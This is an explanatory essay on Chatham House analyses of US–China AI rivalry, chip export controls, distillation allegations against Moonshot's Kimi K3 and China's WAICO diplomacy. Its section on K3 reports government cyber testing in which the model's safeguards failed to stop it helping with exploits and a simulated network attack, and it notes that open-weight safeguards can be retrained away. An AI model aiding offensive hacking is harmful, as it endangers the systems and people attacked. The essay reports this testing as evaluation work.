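# Chatham House on US-China AI competition and technology geopolitics

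## Chatham House and its account of the AI race

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London policy institute founded in 1920. It is a registered charity funded by grants, donations and membership fees from governments, foundations, companies and individuals. Its researchers were writing about technological rivalry between the United States and China well before the current wave of artificial intelligence. *US–China Strategic Competition*, a research paper from Donald Trump's first term, described "a race for global technological supremacy" beneath the tariff dispute of the time.

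Chatham House has no official view of who is winning the AI race. It states in a disclaimer that it holds no opinions of its own and that authors are responsible for what they write. Its authors differ a good deal on this subject. Most of them work in four research programmes: US and the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe, and the Digital Society Programme, which studies AI governance and brings technology companies and governments together to talk. Alex Krasodomski directs the Digital Society Programme, where Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow and Rowan Wilkinson a research associate. James Kynge joined the Asia-Pacific Programme in September 2025 after 28 years at the *Financial Times*, mostly as its Global China editor and Beijing bureau chief.

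Their work comes in formats that differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence. An expert comment is a signed article, three or four minutes long, that makes one argument and has little room for evidence against it. It is good evidence of what its author thinks, but weaker evidence that the author is right. A research paper has chapters, sources and recommendations, and a reader can follow its footnotes back to the data. A roundtable is a private discussion, often under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The rule makes officials franker, but nobody outside the room can tell whether a point came from a minister's adviser or a lobbyist.

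A few terms recur in this debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. US export controls restrict China's access to those chips and to the tools for making them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy, as distinct from the invention of the best model. A middle power cannot match the US or China in AI but wants a say in how people build, use and govern it. Many middle powers now pursue sovereign AI, the ability to influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with their national interests. WAICO is the World Artificial Intelligence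 Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Doubts about the word "race"

Chatham House and Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute in the US, invited more than 50 senior policy people from the US and the UK to two roundtables, in London on 8 October 2024 and in Washington on 29 October. Aspen Digital's account of them, *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*, came out in February 2025. Krasodomski and both Wilkinsons co-wrote it, and the Center for Responsible Innovation supported the work.

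The London participants reasoned that because the UK cannot outcompete China in developing AI, winning a race is not a realistic goal for it. They warned against reducing relations with China to a technology arms race, and some suggested seeking common ground with Beijing on AI safety. One described the task as "turning inward", by which the group meant asking which domestic problems better public use of AI could solve. In Washington, the organisers asked what winning the race would achieve. Supporters of the national-security view hold that the US needs the biggest and most capable models as a deterrent. Participants with a background in nuclear disarmament answered that this thinking could block international work on AI governance, much as military competition had impeded nuclear safety.

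The Washington group argued that a country gains from AI only if its people and firms adopt it, and that fear of losing jobs or privacy slows adoption. It therefore counted retraining schemes, a federal privacy law and support for small firms as competition policy. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the organisers had deliberately set national security aside. The meeting therefore never tested its broader view against the strongest argument for racing, which is that a rival with better models might use them for military advantage regardless of American retraining schemes. The guests also came from only two countries, both allies. Aspen Digital added a note that the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had since overturned much of what people assumed competition required.

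Krasodomski continued this criticism in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), urging readers to take seriously a warning about AI risk from the US developer Anthropic, but not to let it become an excuse for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### How strong is China?

The institute's China specialists mostly accept that there is a race and ask who is ahead. William Matthews (2025), then a senior research fellow in the Asia-Pacific Programme, wrote *The world should take the prospect of Chinese tech dominance seriously* in the last week of January 2025, just after DeepSeek's new model had sent US technology shares down. He judged that the US still led in most emerging technologies, but that China was a close competitor in AI and robotics and led in electric vehicles, batteries and nuclear energy.

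Matthews's concern about Chinese dominance was based on the diffusion of AI. He said that putting AI to work arguably matters more for productivity than inventing it. The US was already strong at this, but China was well placed to deploy new technology at scale because it produces around 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, about double the US share, and dominates the processing of critical minerals. AI that improves logistics and production would make Chinese factories more productive, and the gains would fund further growth. Matthews thought it possible, though perhaps not the most likely outcome, that China would rapidly eclipse the US.

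However, a large manufacturing base only shows where AI could be used. Matthews's main precedent is China's rise to dominance in electric vehicles and lithium batteries, which it achieved by concentrating state and industrial effort on a field that, as he noted, had no clear leader. Frontier AI did have a clear leader, so the precedent is less helpful than it looks.

By November the tone was much stronger. Chatham House's expert comment *China's tech advance means Western corporations must adapt to compete* (2025) opened by claiming that China was winning the technology race against the US "in almost all sectors". Its broadest evidence was a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which put China ahead of the US in 57 of 64 critical technologies, up from three in 2003–2007. The tracker counts highly cited research papers, which are a reasonable early sign of where a field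 is going but a poor measure of who sells the best product today.

The comment's case studies are persuasive about the products they cover, but none of them concerns AI models. A Chinese vaccine undercut the American company Merck's by 60 per cent. Chinese carmakers took 7.4 per cent of European passenger car sales in September 2025, up from 3.9 per cent at the start of the year. Six of the world's top ten wind turbine makers in 2024 were Chinese, with turbines up to 50 per cent cheaper than Western ones. The comment's only evidence on AI is a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that China would win the AI race. Huang had a commercial interest in persuading Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips in China.

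The two comments measure different things, so they don't show that China overtook the US between January and November. Kynge's essay in the institute's magazine the following month, *Can the West recover from China's hi-tech knockout blow?* (2025), explains China's advantage more clearly. Chatham House's *From the Editor* (2025) summarises the essay as saying that China now makes technology products as well as anyone and considerably more cheaply. One of Kynge's examples is the mining magnate Andrew Forrest, who dropped a plan to make motors for electric mining trucks in Britain and moved the work to China, while building up the company's research in Oxford.

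Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, an expert comment of 16 December 2025, also focuses on price. It argues that US companies were under pressure because language models were reaching a plateau, with each gain costing more, and few users were paying. If investors lost faith, US developers would cut staff, raise prices and look for defence contracts, leaving the cheaper end of the world market open. Chinese developers, who have state and private money and prefer small, inexpensive open models, could take over that end of the market, especially in developing countries where China already builds digital infrastructure. Each layer added to that infrastructure makes switching harder, so Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world.

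The comment presents this as one hypothetical future, and half of its premise, that models would plateau, has since proved false. Only four months later, Katja Bego wrote in the paper discussed below that the technology was still improving rapidly and that the difficulty was making money from it. By the end of 2026, frontier models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument about profit still stands. Weak profits could burst a bubble even if models keep improving, but the aftermath would probably differ from the scenario, because US companies with improving models would have more to sell than the retreating firms it describes.

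### Bego's case for more than two poles

The institute's fullest treatment of whether the race must be limited to two competitors is Bego (2026), *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*. Bego accepts that the US and China are firmly in the lead at the frontier, but forecasts that the wider market could become multipolar, more fragmented and more closely tied to national security. She wrote the paper for the International Security Programme and is now a senior research fellow in the Europe Programme. The paper went through anonymous peer review and has more than 100 footnotes. The AI Collaborative at the Howard Baker Forum supported it.

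Most usefully, she splits the contest into three parallel races: towards the frontier, diffusion, and application (finding uses for AI). A country can trail in one race and do well in another. She then follows four trends from 2025 and early 2026.

**Defence and dual-use investment.** Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the US and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the 2024 total, and the EU's defence spending reached roughly €381 billion, nearly twice the level of a decade earlier. Bego argues that defence spending can also benefit civilian technology. Silicon Valley grew on Cold War military contracts, and defence orders could likewise give smaller countries early customers and clusters of engineers who later move into civilian work. Combat experience also helps. Ukraine exports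 what it has learned about drones, and Israel ranks seventh in AI by some measures despite being 97th in population. The small scale of European investment remains an obstacle. Venture investment in European dual-use AI rose by around 80 per cent in a year, but from a low base, and US investment in defence technology is still about three times that of the European NATO countries combined.

Bego uses the term "patriotic tech" for AI companies that work closely with their own governments and militaries. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up military use of AI, and Google limited its involvement. By 2026 several large US technology companies were openly taking part in such work. China formalised the relationship earlier through civil–military fusion, a doctrine under which private firms are expected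 to contribute to military modernisation. Bego sees two ways this could lead to a multipolar market. A smaller country whose government and companies work together can concentrate scarce money and talent, as South Korea has done in defence. Foreign customers also begin to doubt that a supplier is independent of its home government, and they look for alternatives. European governments took note when the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the US imposed sanctions on the court in 2025.

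**Sovereign AI.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud storage market. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington could suddenly cut off critical technology. Bego expects governments in this position to pay a "sovereignty premium", accepting more expensive or less mature products from suppliers they trust. Public contracts would then give domestic firms the scale they lack. Her example is Eutelsat, the European satellite operator, whose order book grew in 2025 even though the system run by Starlink, its American rival, was much more mature. The example is somewhat favourable to her argument, because a satellite link that is good enough stays good enough for years. An AI model may not, depending on how fast the leading models improve and how much a buyer loses by using a weaker one. Bego does not expect Europe to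 stop relying on US technology soon, and thinks some military dependencies may take more than a decade to replace.

Bego cites estimates that US companies attracted 75 per cent of global venture investment in AI in 2025, compared with 6 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent each for China and the UK. Venture figures understate AI investment in China, where the government supplied around $56 billion of an estimated $98 billion total. In mid-2025 the US had about 75 per cent of the world's high-performing AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. The largest US cloud companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and projections for 2026 were as high as $700 billion. This spending has raised fears of a valuation bubble. Deutsche Bank calculated that the major AI companies would have to make up a shortfall of some $800 billion by 2028 to recoup their investment.

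If investors stopped paying for this, Bego argues, attention would shift from the frontier to cheap open models and their uses, where China and smaller countries are better placed. Latecomers could buy idle computing equipment at a discount, hire the engineers whom US firms let go, and avoid the leaders' mistakes. But she says the richest companies might instead buy those assets themselves and come out stronger. AI chips also lose value quickly, so a crash would leave less of lasting use than the dot-com crash, which left fibre-optic cables.

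Some of the trends Bego describes could conflict. She acknowledges that if US developers become so important to national security that Washington will not let them fail, public money could sustain frontier spending after private investors pull back. Patriotic tech could therefore prevent the correction that is supposed to open up the market. Bego calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative". She looks only a short way ahead, assumes fairly steady technical progress, and excludes artificial general intelligence. That last exclusion matters because the case for prioritising the frontier above everything else depends largely on what very advanced systems could do for whoever gets them first.

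### The test of late 2026

The Chatham House podcast episode *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (August 2026) put spending on AI, data centres and advanced chipmaking at $2.6 trillion and discussed whether a crash could bring down economies that had overinvested. Shares tied to AI fell sharply that autumn, which partly answered the question.

The December 2025 comment and Bego had both discussed what such a fall might lead to, but share prices can confirm only the first step of their argument. The later steps are that US developers retreat from ordinary customers and that those customers turn to Chinese or domestic models.

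US models are still ahead at the frontier, according to independent rankings from late 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading US models by some months. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) makes the milder claim that China's models are catching up, which fits this evidence better than Huang's prediction of a Chinese victory.

The underlying disagreement in these publications is about how much a lag of a few months matters. It hardly matters to a firm that wants to automate its invoices, and a cheaper model may be the better buy. It could matter a great deal for cyber operations, or for using AI to speed up AI research.

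China's lead in manufacturing, by contrast, is hard to dispute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the US research firm Rhodium Group, describes a Chinese "chokehold" on critical raw materials and on components such as magnets and batteries, which go into industrial robots, humanoids and self-driving vehicles. If AI's value moves from chatbots into machines, the country that assembles the machines gains. But Rhodium Group also notes that, beyond the models themselves, China profits only if it can sell abroad, and that other countries can close their markets.

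The evidence is thinnest on diffusion, partly because the word covers two things. Matthews used it for the spread of AI through China's own factories, while in the bubble comment it refers to the spread of Chinese models through other countries' economies. China could succeed at either without the other, and neither comment gives adoption figures to show how far China has got.

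## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US has tried to protect its lead in frontier AI by keeping advanced AI chips out of China. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. This chokepoint lets Washington try to cut off a rival without having to stop the spread of ideas or engineers. A Chinese lab limited to weaker chips would need more of them, along with more electricity and space, and could run fewer experiments in a year.

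This chokepoint theory fails if Chinese labs can get the same results from less compute, obtain the chips anyway, or make their own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the US also needs Japan and the Netherlands, home to leading makers of chipmaking tools, to restrict China effectively.

In the early 2000s, the US Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors, but the attempt went badly. According to *The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, manufacturers made too many chips to police, buyers could substitute older ones, and the attempt inspired China to work harder on its own industry. AI chips are easier to restrict because they are far more expensive and a frontier lab needs thousands of them in one place. Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry is still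 disputed.

### From denial to bargaining

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment used to make them. It expanded the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. It also used foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad using certain American technology. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, before this period Washington adjusted its controls when threats or technology changed, and did not use them as leverage in negotiations.

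Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Companies in the US and close allied countries, a group in which the law firm Hogan Lovells includes the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing. The rule was mainly new in limiting the middle tier, which made it harder for China to get chips, or time on them, through third countries.

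Companies never had to follow most of the rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) states that they had 120 days from publication to comply. Just before that period ended, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

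The United States then began to bargain with its export controls. In November 2025 it suspended for one year its Affiliates Rule, which extended US blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China suspended new export controls on rare earths in return. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. The terms in the Federal Register limit shipments to China to half the volume that goes to US customers. The government also takes a 25 per cent charge.

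Congress, by contrast, moved to tighten controls. The House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips over the cloud, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

### The April 2026 comment

Chatham House's expert comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) appeared during this back-and-forth. It accepts that the chokepoint theory made sense in the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, but gives three reasons why chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint for AI.

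One problem is smuggling. Demand for AI is so high that many traders will break the rules for profit, and China has allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets, where goods change hands outside authorised channels. The comment compares this with the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped to grow despite controls. It does not estimate how many chips reached China, which matters most because a few hundred would be useful to a university but a frontier lab needs many thousands.

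The comment gives most weight to algorithmic efficiency. Developers can improve their algorithms, design models better and cut the cost of inference (running a trained model). DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its US competitors, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic (AI-generated) training data. Chatham House concedes that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

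Its other example is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone released in 2023 despite US controls on 5G technology. The phone showed that Chinese industry could make a small advanced processor. It is a weak analogy because a phone needs only one such processor, while an AI cluster needs thousands of much larger chips with fast memory and fast links between them.

The remaining reason is diffusion, since smaller models built without the best chips can be valuable once people use them. But diffusion takes compute too, because every query runs on a chip. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand came close to the limit of its computing clusters within 48 hours, and the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, 李 (2026) reported from China in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

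The comment also says Washington changes its policy too often for supply-chain partners, especially the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, to plan. It names no company that lost money or altered an investment as a result. Allied governments had objected to the Diffusion Rule, so its repeal was partly what they wanted. The criticism is more convincing for chipmaking tools, because Dutch and Japanese firms gave up some Chinese sales to support American policy and have reason to object if Washington then trades away its own controls.

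### Does efficiency close the gap?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and a Chinese lab has 25. Each year, better methods available to both labs halve the compute needed to train any given model. A model that takes 100 units today will take 50 next year and 25 the year after, so the Chinese lab can train it two years after the American one. By then the American lab's 100 units will do what 400 units do today, so the Chinese lab stays two years behind.

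If *R* is the ratio between the two labs' compute and *g* is the factor by which both improve each year, the lag in years is log *R* ÷ log *g*. Here that is log 4 ÷ log 2, or two years. Faster shared progress shortens the lag but never removes it. Efficiency gains close the gap only if the lab with less compute improves faster, or if the leader's extra compute stops improving its results.

DeepSeek's low costs don't establish either condition. The company published its main methods, so American labs with more chips could use them too. Moonshot said that K3's new architecture scaled about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of its predecessor, K2, but this figure only compares Moonshot's own models. The returns to extra compute may already be small for a firm that wants to summarise its emails, but US companies at the frontier still expect them to justify the expense and are spending accordingly.

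The efficiency argument does show that controls cannot keep any given capability from China forever. In the example, the Chinese lab eventually trains every model that the American lab has trained. Controls will therefore fail if the aim is to deny China a particular military tool permanently, but they could work if the aim is to stay two years ahead.

### Three layers instead of one

Chatham House proposes that the US and its partners "govern through layers". They would set compute thresholds that affect who can train powerful AI. They would control inference by restricting which queries a model will answer, at what scale and for whom. They would also check the identity of people who access frontier systems through the cloud. Getting around all three controls would be much harder than getting around one.

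Of these layers, thresholds and cloud checks on customers renting processing power still treat compute largely as the point of control. The comment's own objection also applies to a fixed threshold, because if methods double in efficiency each year, a lab can stay under it while training a model that would have needed twice as much compute a year earlier. The comment's case is therefore against relying on chip export controls alone.

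Control of inference is the main change, but it works only while a provider hosts the model. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, nobody else can check the queries. The comment adds that the layers need shared rules, because people get around controls through gaps between national regimes, and that US unpredictability gives other countries a reason to build sovereign AI.

### The case for keeping the controls

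*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, had answered much of this seven months earlier. FDD argues that controls are meant to slow and degrade China's progress and don't have to stop it. Chinese firms with inferior chips need more hardware and power to get the same result, and Chinese founders have named export controls as the main constraint on their work, ahead of money or talent.

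FDD says that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on Nvidia chips that dated from before the controls or were rented abroad. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and could sell to China until BIS tightened the controls in 2023. Either way, DeepSeek used American chips, so its success is poor evidence that Chinese labs can do without them.

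FDD argues that a black market in chips proves that export controls are working. It makes a good point that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at large markups and without warranties, while a training run needs consistent hardware for weeks at a time. Its claim of proof is weaker, because a black market shows only that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, not how many they get. Treating smuggling as a sign of success also makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

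FDD also denies that controls created China's push for self-sufficiency, since Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and US controls took shape only after 2019. Its argument leaves out the restrictions of the early 2000s, and the later controls could still have sped up a programme that began before them. FDD is more persuasive in disputing that selling chips would keep China dependent. After Trump authorised sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in August 2025, official Chinese guidance warned companies not to rely on American chips.

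A year later, Wessner (2026) concluded in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for CSIS, that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and that they should be paired with sustained investment in American innovation. This fits the arithmetic above, since a compute advantage gives the US time, and the benefit depends on how it uses that time.

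### Kimi K3, banned chips and distillation

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of breaking US export controls to build Kimi K3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, Nvidia chips that the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" makes the link to training an inference. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, reported that the US government was investigating.

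When Washington stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it left a gap that Chinese companies may have used to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. The rules were less clear about companies that rented time on someone else's chips instead of buying their own.

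If the allegation is true, Chinese labs can get around the controls and still want the chips. That would support Chatham House's point about enforcement but count against its point about efficiency, because a company proud of its efficient methods apparently still went to some trouble to get the best American hardware. The allegation also shows a gap in FDD's account of smuggling, because a foreign data centre can offer the steady, uniform supply that a black market cannot.

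Kratsios also accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, which would take hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that distillation lets a company skip a significant part of an expensive training process. American labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid rivals from distilling those models.

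McGuire's evidence is that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. Distillation would produce both, but a model could also pick up these habits from the large amount of Claude's writing already on the internet. Beijing rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release and K3's. So short a gap makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from the public version of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers or earlier use of older Claude models. 李 reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted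 that distillation could not account for its performance.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation "IP theft", but AI experts quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Breaking a provider's terms of service is a breach of contract, a lesser charge than theft.

Distillation mainly helps the side that is behind, because the leader has no better model to copy. It could therefore meet the efficiency argument's condition that the weaker side improves faster, and chip controls don't prevent the copying itself. McGuire would tighten the controls anyway, because distillation replaces only part of the training process and Chinese labs need American compute for much of the rest. Chatham House's proposed control of inference would address the copying directly by limiting who can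 send a model millions of queries.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, covers the renting of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

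The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies across linked data centres as well as to single ones. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though US-headquartered companies are exempt if suppliers file reports. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule but restores part of its purpose.

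The rule is a clear move towards the layered approach. It combines a compute threshold with checks on who is using the cloud, and the January terms for the H200 had already required buyers to screen remote users. But it doesn't limit queries to models, and the US acted alone, without the shared rules that Chatham House considers essential. The rule also still depends on US control over the supply of chips, since a data centre in Malaysia has reason to follow American rules on its customers because it needs American chips.

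The politics behind the rule were unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) noted that the rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Huang had admitted to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under US investigation over the supply of American AI compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

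Leaks had also described the former executive as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. According to Rhodium Group, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise Trump on technology, cast doubt on that claim, and Sacks presented Huang's departure as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that the affair gave lawmakers a reason to act against loopholes that Washington had been knowingly protecting.

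### What stricter controls could gain

Rhodium Group modelled two directions for US policy. Under a transactional approach, Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would raise the US advantage in total compute from 6 times China's to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

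| China's own chip production | US advantage in 2030, transactional approach | US advantage in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead. But Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese production. If they are right, strict enforcement with fast Chinese production growth should be compared with a transactional approach with slow growth, and the US advantage is 5 times in both cases. Strict controls would then give the US a larger lead for a few years, but that extra lead would be gone by 2030.

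A larger compute advantage may also gain the US less time than it seems to. If methods improved only as fast as in the earlier example, a sixfold advantage would put China more than two and a half years behind. McGuire puts the actual gap at six to eight months. One likely reason the gap is smaller is that both sides are also adding chips. If each side's effective compute grew tenfold a year (another invented figure), a sixfold advantage would equal a lead of about nine months, and doubling the advantage would add less than four months.

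Whether four months is worth the drawbacks depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe the first country with models that can build their successors would gain a decisive lead. If so, a few months around 2027 could matter more than anything in the table. Huang expects the effects to be gradual, in which case China's chip production matters more. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably commit to neither course, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

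## China's open models and its bid to write AI rules

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the next morning by calling for "a symphony of international cooperation" in AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets Xi's warning against stretching the idea of national security as a dig at the United States. Xi also offered developing countries help with AI and said the technology must stay under human control.

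WAICO is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its agenda is mostly practical, covering training and access to computing power and data for developing states. No major Western democracy joined, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of first-hand accounts for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

### Kynge's argument

In a comment of 13 August, Kynge argues that China's models and its diplomacy depend on each other. Beijing wants countries of the Global South to help it set international norms for AI, but they would have little reason to listen if China had no impressive technology to share. K3 gives them a reason because it performs close to the best American models, costs much less to run, and is open-weight.

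WAICO's membership is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The founders signed on the day K3 came out, so K3 cannot have influenced their decision, though earlier Chinese models might have. Kynge describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, but they include Russia, and Graylin and colleagues also list Belarus and Serbia. Governments already close to Beijing might have joined regardless of its models. Brazil and Indonesia, which have more varied partners, are better examples of the pull Kynge describes. A Chinese official told Kynge privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

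China also promised 5,000 training places over five years, or about 35 a year for each founding member if no other country received any. A small country's digital ministry might value 35 places a year, but they won't do much to close a national skills gap.

Kynge's most useful figure, from the *South China Morning Post*, is that Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. It shows that Chinese models have spread widely, but it overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same model repeatedly. It also doesn't show how many downloads came from the countries Beijing is courting.

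K3 is open, but few public bodies in poorer countries own hardware that can run it. Stored at one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's answers) would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. These bodies are more likely to rent K3 from a company that hosts it, which leaves them dependent on a supplier, or to download a smaller model, such as one of the Qwen series.

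### How good is K3?

Kynge reports that K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and concludes that K3 had reached the forefront of global AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, gives a less flattering assessment. It examined K3's cyber capabilities jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute before Moonshot released the weights.

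The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, to measure how well K3 could develop exploits, which are ways of attacking software through its flaws. K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks but set a record for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in another test, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses, and the testers had given K3 initial access.

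The two results are compatible, because a model can rank third on a general index and still be far behind at hacking. The general ranking is the better guide for a ministry that wants to translate documents, but the cyber result matters more to a defence planner, and it makes "forefront" too strong. The gap may not last. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, reported an analysis by the UK institute that found open models had gained on closed ones in cyber capabilities during the year.

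The assessment also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits and offensive operations. This is awkward for Beijing's message about human control. Even good safeguards would offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users can retrain the model to ignore them. Chinese models are attractive abroad because they are open, but this also means Beijing can't control them once they are released.

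### Will China keep its models open?

Kynge's main reservation is that Beijing might restrict the downloads its appeal depends on. Chinese agencies had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download their models' weights. But lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressuring them to close their models. The labs may not have known of the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the government may have been considering a narrower restriction.

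The restrictions were still under discussion when Kynge wrote, and the talks did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of K3, the most prominent Chinese model of the summer, under a custom licence. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese. That could be true even if Beijing had decided to restrict newer models, because people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded. Beijing already has a legal tool for such restrictions. Its catalogue of restricted technology exports covers some kinds of AI, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

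Companies could also close their models for their own reasons. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs publish weights mainly because it suits their business. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly earn money abroad, where openness helps them win users. Alibaba had already become less open with some of its models, which lab leaders described as a business decision. Kynge's strongest figure comes from Alibaba's Qwen series, so part of Beijing's diplomatic appeal depends on a commercial strategy that the company could change.

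Kynge also worries about jobs in China. Some 320 million people there do gig work without employment protection or social welfare, and Beijing has no comprehensive national policy for workers who lose their jobs to AI. This lack of protection threatens the spread of AI inside China more than the appeal of Chinese models abroad, though a government facing unrest over automation would find it harder to present AI as a shared benefit.

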